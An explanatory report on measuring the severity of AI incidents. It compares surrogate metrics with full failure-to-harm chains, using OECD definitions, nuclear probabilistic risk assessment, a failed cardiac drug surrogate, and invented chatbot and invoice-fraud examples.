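# Measuring the severity of AI incidents: full chains from failure to harm versus surrogate metrics

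## What the severity of an AI incident is and how it can be measured

The severity of an AI incident is the amount of harm that the failure or misuse of an AI system did, or could have done. Companies need to judge severity to decide whether to withdraw a product, and regulators need to judge it to decide which events companies must report. Because the harm is often hard to see or slow to appear, they either rely on something easier to observe, called a surrogate metric, or reconstruct the steps by which the failure harmed a person or institution or caused a financial loss. These steps are the links of a harm chain.

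A hypothetical case shows how far the readings can differ. An online pharmacy's support chatbot tells a customer with rheumatoid arthritis to take her methotrexate once a day. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and daily doses can kill. The pharmacy's engineers look up the model's error rate and find 4 wrong answers in a test of 1,000 questions about doses, which seems small. Its managers look at usage and find that 5,000 customers a month ask about a dose, so about 20 of them get a wrong answer, which seems worse. The customer's doctor looks at the harm to her, which depends on what she did, while the error rate and the number of users stay the same. If she followed the label on the box, she was unharmed. If she took the tablets daily for a week, she may be in hospital with failing bone marrow.

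### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has published definitions that it hopes reporting schemes in different countries will share. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Harm means injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, property includes a company's finances and reputation, and use includes deliberate misuse.

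A hazard involves the same harms as an incident, but it is defined as something that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda add that a hazard can come from the design, the training or the operating context, not only from the model itself. In the pharmacy example, the hazard is a chatbot that answers questions about doses without a pharmacist checking the answers. This hazard exists before any customer uses the chatbot.

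The OECD has found near misses harder to define. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) reserved the term for events in which an AI system almost caused harm and circumstance, rather than a safety measure, prevented it. In its self-driving car example, a car on sale with a known defect is a hazard, a car that fails to stop at an intersection but harms nobody is a near miss, and the same failure is an incident if it causes harm. The OECD's expert group later dropped the separate category because its members saw no objective way to tell when an event had come close to causing harm, and the 2024 definitions count near misses as hazards. The distinction between circumstance and a safety measure can also be unclear. If the arthritis patient had run out of tablets, luck saved her, and if the label warned her, a safety measure did. If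 she only happened to glance at the label, it is hard to say which it was.

Merging near misses with other potential harms loses information that is useful for measuring severity. In the more useful sense, a near miss is an event that progressed towards harm but stopped, for whatever reason, before it hurt anyone. If a chatbot recommends twenty wrong doses and patients ignore them, those events are evidence of how often the chatbot errs and how often patients catch its errors. A chatbot that nobody has used yet provides no such evidence. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), keeps near misses as a category. It defines them as events with an imminent potential for harm and places them in a wider class of "harm issues", in which harm did not occur but had a reasonable probability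 of occurring.

Other industries use the words differently. Aviation rules call an event that killed or injured someone an "accident", while an "incident" may only have threatened safety, so counts of aviation incidents and AI incidents measure different things. The choice of definition also determines what data exist. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, including the "level of risk materialization", or how far a risk has turned into harm.

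### Actual severity, potential severity and risk

Actual severity is how much harm an incident did. Potential severity is how much harm it could have done, weighted by how likely that was. Risk concerns the future and combines how often such events start, how likely they are to lead to harm, and how much harm results when they do.

The pharmacy example shows how actual severity, potential severity and risk differ. Suppose that patients act on one wrong answer in ten, and that one in four of those who act on it goes to hospital. A single wrong answer then has a potential severity of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 hospital admissions, even if the patient who received it never took a tablet and the actual severity was zero. With 20 wrong answers a month, the risk is 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 admissions a month. If the pharmacy doubles its customers, the risk doubles, but the potential severity of each wrong answer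 and the actual severity of past incidents stay the same.

The potential harm of one event is easily confused with a forecast of harm across many events, and the official definitions do little to separate the two. The OECD papers describe potential harm as often "expressed as the risk or likelihood" of harm, which combines them. Of the definitions of risk that Perset and colleagues collected, the one from the International Organization for Standardization, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", covers good surprises as well as bad ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can at least be quantified.

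Some severity scales also mix actual and potential harm. An early CSET scale, for example, put events that killed people on the same level as events that almost did. Rating the two separately changes how severe a real case looks. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of criteria for deciding which incidents call for an international response on ten documented cases. In one, a platform for AI agents had left a database exposed. On a five-level scale, they rated the harm that occurred at level 2 or 3, and the harm that could have followed if someone had exploited the flaw at level 4 or 5. The higher rating is a worst case that ignores likelihood, so it is simpler to state than potential severity proper, but it probably overstates flaws that few attackers would ever have found.

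Almost every calculation also involves exposure, a baseline and uplift. Exposure is the number of opportunities for a given harm to occur, such as dose questions at the pharmacy or miles driven by a self-driving car. The baseline is what would have happened, or how much harm would have occurred, without the AI system. Uplift is the increase over the baseline. If human staff on a telephone line would have given 1 wrong dose in 1,000 answers, then 5 of the chatbot's 20 monthly errors would have occurred anyway, and its uplift is 15 errors a month. In cases of misuse, uplift usually means the extra ability an AI system gives someone trying to do damage.

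Hoffmann and Frase include the baseline in their definition by counting a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. An investigator can often apply that test to one patient, but applying it to many is harder because nobody can tell which 5 of the 20 errors a human would also have made. Gomez and colleagues studied psychological harm from talking to chatbots and found that the question could not be answered for a single interaction. They recommend monitoring such harms for abnormal changes from a baseline rate, much as banks monitor fraud losses.

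### Reading a harm chain backwards or forwards

Engineers have long traced the chain between failure and harm in both directions. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of two complementary methods. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts with an event such as a loss of coolant and branches forward according to whether each safety system works, with a probability for each branch.

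The pharmacy's chain, traced backwards, starts with a patient in hospital. She took a week's worth of daily doses because of an answer on a website, and the answer reached her because nobody checked it. The harm is known, but there can be considerable doubt about its causes. Participants in the OECD's workshops warned that the causal chain of an AI incident may be hard to prove. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers six categories for the link between a system and an incident, including direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and human error, and lets a reporter select several. At least two apply to the invented pharmacy case, because the chatbot's output was a direct cause and the patient relied on it too much when she trusted it over the printed label.

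Read forwards from the 4 errors in 1,000 test questions, the chain is a forecast, because the hospital admission at the other end has not happened. It can be drawn with the same boxes and arrows as an investigation, but each link after the first needs an estimate of how often people act on the answer and how badly they fare, and a mistake in any estimate carries through to the total. A forecaster can also miss a path. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can list the ways a system fails in advance, which suits a reactor better than a language model that people use for open-ended purposes and whose errors may not look like errors. For example, a model can state a wrong dose as fluently as a correct one.

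An investigator of a near miss can establish what happened before the event stopped, but must forecast the harm it could have caused if it had continued.

### Surrogates and what they offer

Four surrogates are in common use:

- Capability scores give a model's performance on a test, for example the share of software flaws it can find.
- Computing power is the amount of calculation that went into training a model.
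- Release counts are the number of models, or of models above some level of ability, that developers have made available.
- Incident counts are the number of events that a database has recorded in a given period.

Surrogate metrics are appealing because they are available early and cost little. A developer knows how much computing power a training run used before anyone outside uses the model, and a capability test takes days, while a study of injured patients could take years. A regulator who waits for proof of harm may act too late to prevent it.

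A harm chain takes more work and time to build, and parts of it will be guesswork, but its last link is the harm itself. It also shows where a safeguard would help. At the pharmacy, a rule that sends dose questions to a human might prevent more admissions than halving the error rate would. Jackson and colleagues argue that modelling AI risk requires structured accounts of how harm arises, not just isolated capability measures. A surrogate can still be good enough for some decisions if it rises and falls with the harm. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between types of system. For example, a chatbot that misstates a shop's opening hours in 5% of its answers has more than ten times the pharmacy's error rate but may never hurt anyone.

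### The dimensions of harm

Even when the whole chain from failure to harm is known, the harm can be measured along several dimensions. Perset and Aranda list eleven, drawn from over 30 frameworks and legal instruments. The most important for judging severity are type, magnitude, the number of people affected, reversibility and duration.

Type is the kind of loss: physical, psychological, financial, reputational, environmental, or a violation of rights. One incident can cause several, as when the arthritis patient is ill, frightened and out of work. Hoffmann and Frase divide the types into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which people generally cannot observe directly. Their example is a child who watches a violent video. An onlooker can see the video and any tears, but the child could be harmed without crying, and the harm is harder to verify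 afterwards than a broken arm. Records of AI incidents will therefore tend to be more reliable about injuries and financial losses than about distress.

Magnitude is how bad the harm is for each person or organisation affected. According to Perset and colleagues, words such as "minor" and "severe" risk being vague and subjective, while numerical thresholds are partly arbitrary and hard to apply internationally, since the same sum in dollars means different things in different countries. The OECD leaves each jurisdiction to decide what makes an incident "serious", and laws define the term differently.

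The number of people affected can matter more to an incident's severity than the harm to any one person. Gomez and colleagues cite an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. They suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity and the whole pattern 4 or 5. Yet when they applied the written descriptions of each level in the scale they used, the episode did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm, because distress and loss of dignity did not fit the descriptions well.

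Reversibility is the extent to which a harm can be undone. A patient's blood count may recover, for example, but a death is permanent. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversible harm as a separate criterion, and also ask whether anyone can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore the affected society to its earlier state. Duration is hard to determine for some harms. A wrong dose has a first day and a last day, but what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions" are low-level and continuous across a large population, with no event to mark the start or the end.

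Combining these dimensions into one number requires deciding how many weeks of illness equal a lost month's wages, or how many frightened people equal an injured one. That decision is hidden in a surrogate metric and visible in a full harm chain, but neither method settles it. Reporting forms mostly do not address it. The OECD's 2025 framework requires a severity label and a type of harm, but deaths, injuries, losses, the number of people affected and the breadth of deployment (the closest item on the form to exposure) are optional. A report can therefore label an event a "serious incident" without giving any figures to support the label.

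Several kinds of evidence help show how well surrogates and chains measure harm. Theory, much of it older than modern AI, gives conditions under which a surrogate tracks an outcome, and audits check whether existing AI measures meet those conditions. Incident records provide cases, and combining them with a count of exposure gives rates. Controlled experiments measure single links, such as how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, and experts estimate the links that researchers cannot ethically or practically test. Investigations of single incidents show how much of a chain investigators can reconstruct afterward. Testing legal thresholds against real cases shows which harms a severity rule would catch or miss.

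## When a surrogate measure tracks the harm

Nuclear engineers and medical researchers have relied on surrogate metrics for decades, and in both fields people later estimated or counted the deaths. The nuclear surrogates were conservative, but one was a poor guide to which improvements would save lives. In medicine, a surrogate led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed patients.

### Core damage, radioactive release and death

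Engineers estimate how dangerous a nuclear plant is with a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how often accidents would happen and what they would lead to. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, describe three levels of assessment, each with its own measures:

- Level 1 estimates core damage frequency, or how often per year of operation an accident would severely damage the fuel in the reactor.
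- Level 2 adds the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and estimates how often radioactive material would escape from it. The main US measure is large early release frequency, which covers only big releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate.
- Level 3 adds the weather, the local population and the emergency response, and estimates the effects on people's health.

Each level adds links to the harm chain, and few countries continue to Level 3. Gordon and colleagues found that Level 1 and 2 assessments are common for operating reactors, but Level 3 assessments are not. Regulators also disagree about what makes a release "large". Some set a threshold amount of radioactive caesium, while others count any release that would force people to move away for a long time.

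The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) states its safety goals as limits on the risk to people. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) gives the two health objectives that the NRC adopted in 1986. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Only a Level 3 assessment can estimate these two risks, according to *Level 3 PRA Project*, an NRC web page about its later research. Most plants did not have one, so the NRC used large early release frequency as the surrogate for early deaths and core damage frequency as the surrogate for cancer deaths.

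To set limits on the surrogates, the NRC's staff worked backwards from the health objectives. A person's yearly risk of death from a type of accident is the accident's frequency multiplied by the probability that the person dies if it happens. The highest acceptable frequency is therefore the objective divided by that probability. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), a paper from an advocacy group for new reactors, reproduces the calculation. The probabilities of death come from an earlier Level 3 assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia.

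| Step | Early death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from all other causes | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Health objective (0.1% of that risk) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability that a person nearby dies if the accident happens | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Highest frequency that meets the objective | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Limit after rounding down | 10⁻⁵ (large early release) | 10⁻⁴ (core damage) |

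A plant exactly at the limit of one large early release every 100,000 years would give a person nearby a yearly risk of 10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷, below the objective of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A plant at the core damage limit would create a cancer risk of 10⁻⁴ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the cancer objective.

The NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* (2004), which Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote, derives the same release limit in a different way. The analysts imagined one person in each of 16 equal sectors around a plant. If the radioactive plume killed exactly one of them, the probability of death would be 1/16, or about 0.06. Averaged over the weather, the plume covered only about a third of a sector, which lowered the probability to about 0.02. Dividing 5 × 10⁻⁷ by 0.02 gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which the analysts rounded down to 10⁻⁵ as well. The agreement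 is partly due to generous rounding, but it suggests that the limit does not depend on one plant's data alone.

The staff made these limits deliberately pessimistic by assuming that one very bad accident accounts for all of the risk and, in the cancer calculation, that the containment always fails. White points out that the accident behind the core damage limit contributed only 0.2% of Surry's cancer risk, and the one behind the release limit only 8% of its early-death risk. Another early release at Surry was 16 times as frequent as the accident behind the release limit, but contributed only about 2.5 times as much risk because it was much less deadly. Large early release frequency gives every such release the same weight, so it is a crude measure of how many people would die. Because the release limit is pessimistic, a plant that stays under it probably still meets the health objective.

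### What the full chain showed

The NRC has since carried out a Level 3 study of a real, unnamed plant with two reactors. In the Federal Register (2026), it announced a draft summary that completes the project, after 21 draft reports. One of those drafts, *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* (Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues, 2022), lets us compare surrogates and harm directly. It covers one reactor running at power and accidents that begin with events such as equipment failures, power cuts or flooding inside the plant. The team modelled the plant as it was in 2012 and again with later upgrades, mainly better seals on the coolant pumps and backup equipment for long power cuts.

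| Measure, per year of operation | Plant in 2012 | With upgrades | Reduction | Limit or objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 59% | 10⁻⁴ |
| Large early release frequency | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 39% | 10⁻⁵ |
| Individual risk of early death | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 6% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Individual risk of cancer death | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 63% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

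Sancaktar and colleagues concluded that the plant has "substantial margin" to both health objectives. The margins were much smaller on the surrogate measures. In 2012 the plant's core damage frequency was about two-thirds of the limit, while its cancer risk was 77 times below the objective. Its large early release frequency was 11 times below the limit, while its early-death risk was about 1.5 million times below the objective. The main reason is that people would usually have time to leave. Dividing the early-death risk by the release frequency gives a probability of death of about 4 in 10 million per release, whereas the NRC had assumed 3 in 100 in its derivation.

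The effect of the upgrades matters more than the margins for judging severity. Core damage frequency and cancer risk fell by similar proportions, so core damage frequency was a good surrogate for cancer risk. Large early release frequency fell by 39%, but early-death risk fell by only 6%. Most of the early-death risk came from one kind of accident that the upgrades do little to prevent, in which coolant escapes through pipes connecting the reactor to other systems. The discrepancy hardly matters at this plant because early deaths were already so unlikely. At a more dangerous plant, an engineer who chose upgrades by their effect on release frequency could spend money preventing the wrong accidents.

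The Level 3 figures are also calculations, and some depend heavily on assumptions. The team assumed that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. When they used a model that disregards small doses, the cancer risk fell by a factor of more than 100. They also simulated each accident for seven days, without counting any late repairs, and found that the containment eventually failed in about 64% of core damage accidents. Stopping the simulation after about two days cut that share to below 20%. Siu and colleagues recount that after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, critics complained that risk assessments gave much lower accident frequencies than a simple count of the world's major reactor accidents, and had not predicted what happened at Fukushima.

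The figures in the table also leave out fires, earthquakes and periods when the reactor is shut down, which the NRC covers in other volumes, and the whole project excludes sabotage. Core damage frequency does not include accidents in the pools of water where plants keep spent fuel. In *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined a large earthquake that causes releases from both the reactors and the pools. In one version, the reactors alone would give a person within ten miles about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer, and the pools would raise this to about 2 in 1,000. The team found such combined accidents so rare that they added little to the total risk, but establishing this took a separate study. According to Gordon and colleagues, some regulators use a broader measure, fuel damage frequency, which includes the pools.

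### A surrogate that failed in medicine

In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of an outcome patients care about, such as having a stroke. The biostatistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for such measurements in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually break this standard down into four conditions:

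1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. For patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome does not depend on whether they received the treatment.

If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the last condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), which means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate. This is a much stronger requirement than correlation. It is hard to establish because researchers need data on the true outcome to test it, and a trial may show no leftover effect only because it was too small to detect one.

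The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed what can happen when doctors rely on a correlation. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors prescribed these drugs in the hope of preventing deaths. The trial's investigators gave the drugs to heart attack survivors. For the main comparison, they took only the patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo.

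Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. These killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

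The extra beats were probably in large part a sign of damaged heart muscle, so suppressing them left the damage in place. The drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms. The association between extra beats and death was real, but doctors could not use it to predict what would happen when they suppressed the extra beats with these drugs.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, a term from *Criteria for Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007).

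The paradox can arise with the invented pharmacy chatbot. At the rates assumed earlier, the chatbot's errors lead to 6 hospital admissions a year. The pharmacy then installs a new version that makes half as many errors but explains its answers so convincingly that patients act on four in ten wrong answers instead of one in ten.

| Per year | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about doses | 60,000 | 60,000 |
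| Wrong answers | 240 | 120 |
| Patients who act on a wrong answer | 24 | 48 |
| Hospital admissions | 6 | 12 |

The new version is more accurate, but hospital admissions double. In both versions, only wrong answers lead to admissions, so accuracy is correlated with safety within each version. However, a wrong answer leads to an admission 2.5% of the time with the old version and 10% of the time with the new one. This violates Prentice's last condition, because a patient's risk depends on which version she used as well as on whether its answer was right. More accuracy testing would not reveal the problem. The pharmacy would have to find out what patients do with the answers.

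### When a surrogate is safe to use

The nuclear and medical cases point to three conditions for relying on a surrogate:

- The path from the surrogate to the harm is known and stable.
- No important path to the harm goes around the surrogate.
- Nobody has both a reason and a way to improve the surrogate without reducing the harm.

The NRC could apply one pair of limits to many plants because the plants were similar. White notes that the limits rest on assumptions specific to large water-cooled reactors and the way accidents develop in them. For newer designs, the NRC has written rules that do not depend on the reactor technology. The American Nuclear Society's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026) quotes these rules as calling for "comprehensive risk metrics" that the regulator finds acceptable.

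Some AI systems could meet the requirement of a stable path from surrogate to harm. How badly a car injures a pedestrian depends mostly on the speed and angle of the impact, and a software update does not change how the human body responds to that impact. The number of high-speed collisions should therefore remain a reasonable surrogate for serious injuries from one version of a self-driving car to the next. With a chatbot, the path depends on what people believe and do, which can change with the model's style, its reputation or the kind of people who use it. A developer could release several versions before anyone had measured how users respond to the first.

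Harm that bypasses the surrogate is easiest to rule out for narrow systems. Software that looks for broken bones in X-rays can miss a fracture or report one that isn't there, and a hospital can count both errors. For a general-purpose model, Jackson and colleagues' objection to classical risk assessment applies, because nobody can list all the ways the model might fail. Harm from deliberate misuse is even harder to rule out, because an attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another. A surrogate that covers only the blocked route can therefore improve while the danger stays the same.

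The need to avoid gaming follows from Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it as a means of control. The heart drugs failed without anyone trying to cheat, but a company whose sales or legal duties depend on a score has an obvious reason to. If a regulator judged pharmacy chatbots by their error rate on a published list of questions, a developer could train its model on that list and leave patients no safer. Secret questions and outside testers would reduce the problem, but a developer could still concentrate on the kinds of question it expects to face and neglect the rest.

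The NRC protects itself against this pressure partly by not deciding on numbers alone. Siu and colleagues explain that it also considers safety margins, compliance with existing rules and whether there are several independent layers of protection. White reports that the NRC's staff wanted to make the two health objectives a licensing requirement for new kinds of reactor, but the commissioners rejected this. The proposed rule instead let applicants propose their own risk measure and show that they met it. This suits unusual designs better, but it also gives companies a say in how the regulator will judge them. AI developers who select their own safety tests have a similar influence, often without a regulator that must approve their choice.

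### Harms that are rare or slow

The case for surrogates is strongest when nobody can observe the harm in time. In the Level 3 study, Sancaktar and colleagues calculated that internal accidents at the reactor would cause more than one early death within 50 miles less often than once in 100 billion years, which is too rare for a regulator to check by observation. Core damage at one such reactor, at about once in 15,000 years, is also too rare to count, but pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability. Radiation can also cause cancers that appear too late, and are too few compared with the normal number, to be identified. The team expects cancers from the accidents it modelled to be statistically undetectable.

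Doctors face the same difficulty with slow diseases. Regulators approve HIV drugs based on how much they reduce the virus in the blood, because waiting for trial patients to develop AIDS or die would delay effective treatment for years. Some AI harms would also be rare or slow. A system might help someone cause a disaster that has never happened before, or long use of a chatbot might gradually weaken a person's judgement.

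The NRC chooses a pessimistic probability of death and sets the limit from it. This method suits decisions about whether to allow something, but it requires a believable worst case. Analysts can work one out for a reactor because it contains a known quantity of radioactive material and they can calculate where the wind would carry it. Nobody has an equally well-founded upper limit on the harm that one failure of a general-purpose AI model could do. The method is also less suited to rating incidents after they happen, because two events with the same surrogate value can hurt vastly different numbers of people.

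When outcomes become known, researchers can check the surrogate against them. In *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments* (2000), Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed comparing many trials to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true outcome. A chain of pharmacies could do something similar by giving different versions of a chatbot to different branches and comparing the change in error rate with the change in hospital admissions. Each pharmacy would have only 6 or 12 admissions a year, so the chain would need many branches or several years of data to get a clear answer.

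## How a chain from failure to harm is built

An analyst who has no trustworthy surrogate metric must estimate the harm link by link. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides this work into two parts. Scenario building sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation assigns probabilities and amounts of harm to those steps. The paper finds that most work on AI does the two separately, so researchers tend to quantify whatever they can measure rather than the steps that matter most.

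### From a starting event to a loss

Invoice fraud is a convenient example because the harm is money. In this invented case, a criminal gang uses a language model to write emails that seem to come from a building firm's suppliers. Each email asks the accounts department to pay the next invoice into a new bank account, which belongs to the gang. An analyst could build the chain as follows:

1. Fix the harm and its unit. Here it is the number of dollars the firm loses in a year.
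2. Fix the starting event. The gang sends a fraudulent email, and it sends the firm 100 of them a year, which is the exposure.
3. List the steps between. The email arrives, a clerk believes it and changes the supplier's bank details, and the firm pays.
4. Mark the barriers that could stop each step. The firm has a spam filter, a clerk who may be suspicious and a rule that staff must phone the supplier before changing its details. The bank has its own fraud checks.
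5. Give each step a probability, assuming that the steps before it have happened.
6. Attach a distribution of harm to each ending.

Touzet and colleagues add that a scenario should state its preconditions. This one requires a firm that pays by bank transfer and accepts account changes by email.

Suppose half of the emails get past the filter, the clerk believes one in ten of those, staff skip the phone call one time in ten, and the bank lets through 80% of the resulting payments. Each email then has five possible endings.

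| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the email | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The clerk does not believe it | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The phone call exposes it | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.045 |
| The bank stops the payment | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.001 |
| The gang receives the money | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.004 |

Only the last ending costs the firm much. If the firm loses $20,000 in half of the thefts, $50,000 in 40% and $200,000 in 10%, the average loss is $50,000 per theft. The expected loss is then 100 × 0.004 × $50,000 = $20,000 a year.

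The firm should also see about 4.6 near misses a year, in which the clerk believed the email but the phone call or the bank stopped the theft. Thefts happen only about once every two and a half years, so the firm can check its estimates for the filter and the clerk much sooner by using near misses.

### Event trees and fault trees

The table above is an event tree written out in rows. An event tree can become very large, because ten yes-or-no branchings can produce 1,024 endings. It also covers only the paths that begin with the chosen event. This tree begins with an email, so it has no branch for a theft in which a dishonest employee enters the gang's account number.

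In a fault tree, the analyst puts the payment to a fraudster at the top and works down to its possible causes through two kinds of logical gate. An event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it does, while an OR gate needs just one. The analyst can then find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the outcome. For the building firm, one such set is a deceived clerk, a skipped phone call and a bank that lets the payment through. Another is a dishonest employee and the same failure by the bank. Because both sets require the bank to let the payment through, a better check there would block both paths, while a stricter rule about phone calls would block only the first.

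Touzet and colleagues suggest using minimal cut sets to decide what to quantify first, because they are the most direct routes to failure. However, the shortest set is not always the most likely. For example, a set that depends on theft by an employee may be short, but few firms employ someone who would steal.

Engineers often combine the two trees. The event tree branches on whether each barrier holds, and a fault tree for each barrier gives the probability that it fails. A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at one central event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right.

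Fault trees work best for systems whose parts have known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network in the same way. Harm can also occur when no part has failed. The firm's software might mark a supplier as "verified" when a clerk schedules the phone call, so a colleague pays the supplier before anyone has made the call. For such cases, Touzet and colleagues describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts represent a system as controllers and feedback and look for instructions that are unsafe in context. The method helps them find scenarios but does not provide the scenarios' probabilities.

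### When links depend on each other

If two steps each have a probability of 0.1 and are independent, the probability that both happen is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they always happen together, it is 0.1. For the building firm, the two steps could be the clerk believing an email and skipping the phone call. If every clerk who believes an email also skips the call, the expected loss rises from $20,000 to $200,000 a year, even though each step still has a probability of 0.1.

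The chain already allows for this, because the analyst is supposed to estimate how often staff skip the call after a clerk has believed a fraudulent email, but the available figure is often the rate at which staff skip calls in general. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Checking every pair soon becomes laborious, because five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45.

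A Bayesian network represents such dependence directly, in a diagram where each node is an uncertain event or quantity and each arrow shows that one affects another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. We can use the network to calculate how the probability of one event changes when we learn about another.

Suppose that one working day in ten is very busy. On busy days clerks believe 55% of the emails that reach them and skip 55% of the calls, and on other days they do each 5% of the time. Averaged over all days, each mistake still happens 10% of the time. The probability that both happen is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325, more than three times what it would be if the mistakes were independent, so the expected loss is $65,000. We can also use the network in reverse. If we learn that a clerk believed a fraudulent email,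 the probability that the day was busy rises from 10% to 55%, and the probability that staff skipped the call rises from 10% to 32.5%.

A standard Bayesian network cannot represent feedback loops, because its arrows cannot lead back to where they started. Fraud has such a loop. If the firm enforces phone calls, the gang may start to imitate suppliers' voices, and the firm may then change its checks again. An analyst can give each month its own set of nodes, so that the gang's behaviour in May affects the firm's in June, but this multiplies the number of estimates needed. The probability table for a node also grows quickly as more nodes point to it. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 32 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess.

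Repeated attempts can depend on each other too. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker uses the failure of the first 100 attempts to design the next one. A model that treats the attempts as identical and independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Touzet and colleagues also suggest modelling dependence with Markov chains, in which each stage depends on the one before, and copulas, which are functions that join separate probability distributions. Copulas can represent quantities that rise and fall together without modelling the cause.

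### Carrying ranges through the chain

The figures in the fraud chain look more certain than such estimates usually are. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure, for each of four figures, that the true value lies between half and double the estimate: the number of emails, the share the clerk believes, the share of calls that staff skip, and the average theft.

Multiplying all the low values together gives a loss of $1,250 a year, and multiplying all the high values gives $320,000. This range is too wide if the errors are independent, because some will probably cancel out. Analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If each estimate follows a lognormal distribution, in which a value is as likely to be less than half the middle value as more than double it, the 90% range for the loss is $5,000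 to $80,000. The middle value is still $20,000, but the average is about $28,500 because the high results pull it up. Multiplying the four best guesses therefore underestimates the expected loss by about 30%.

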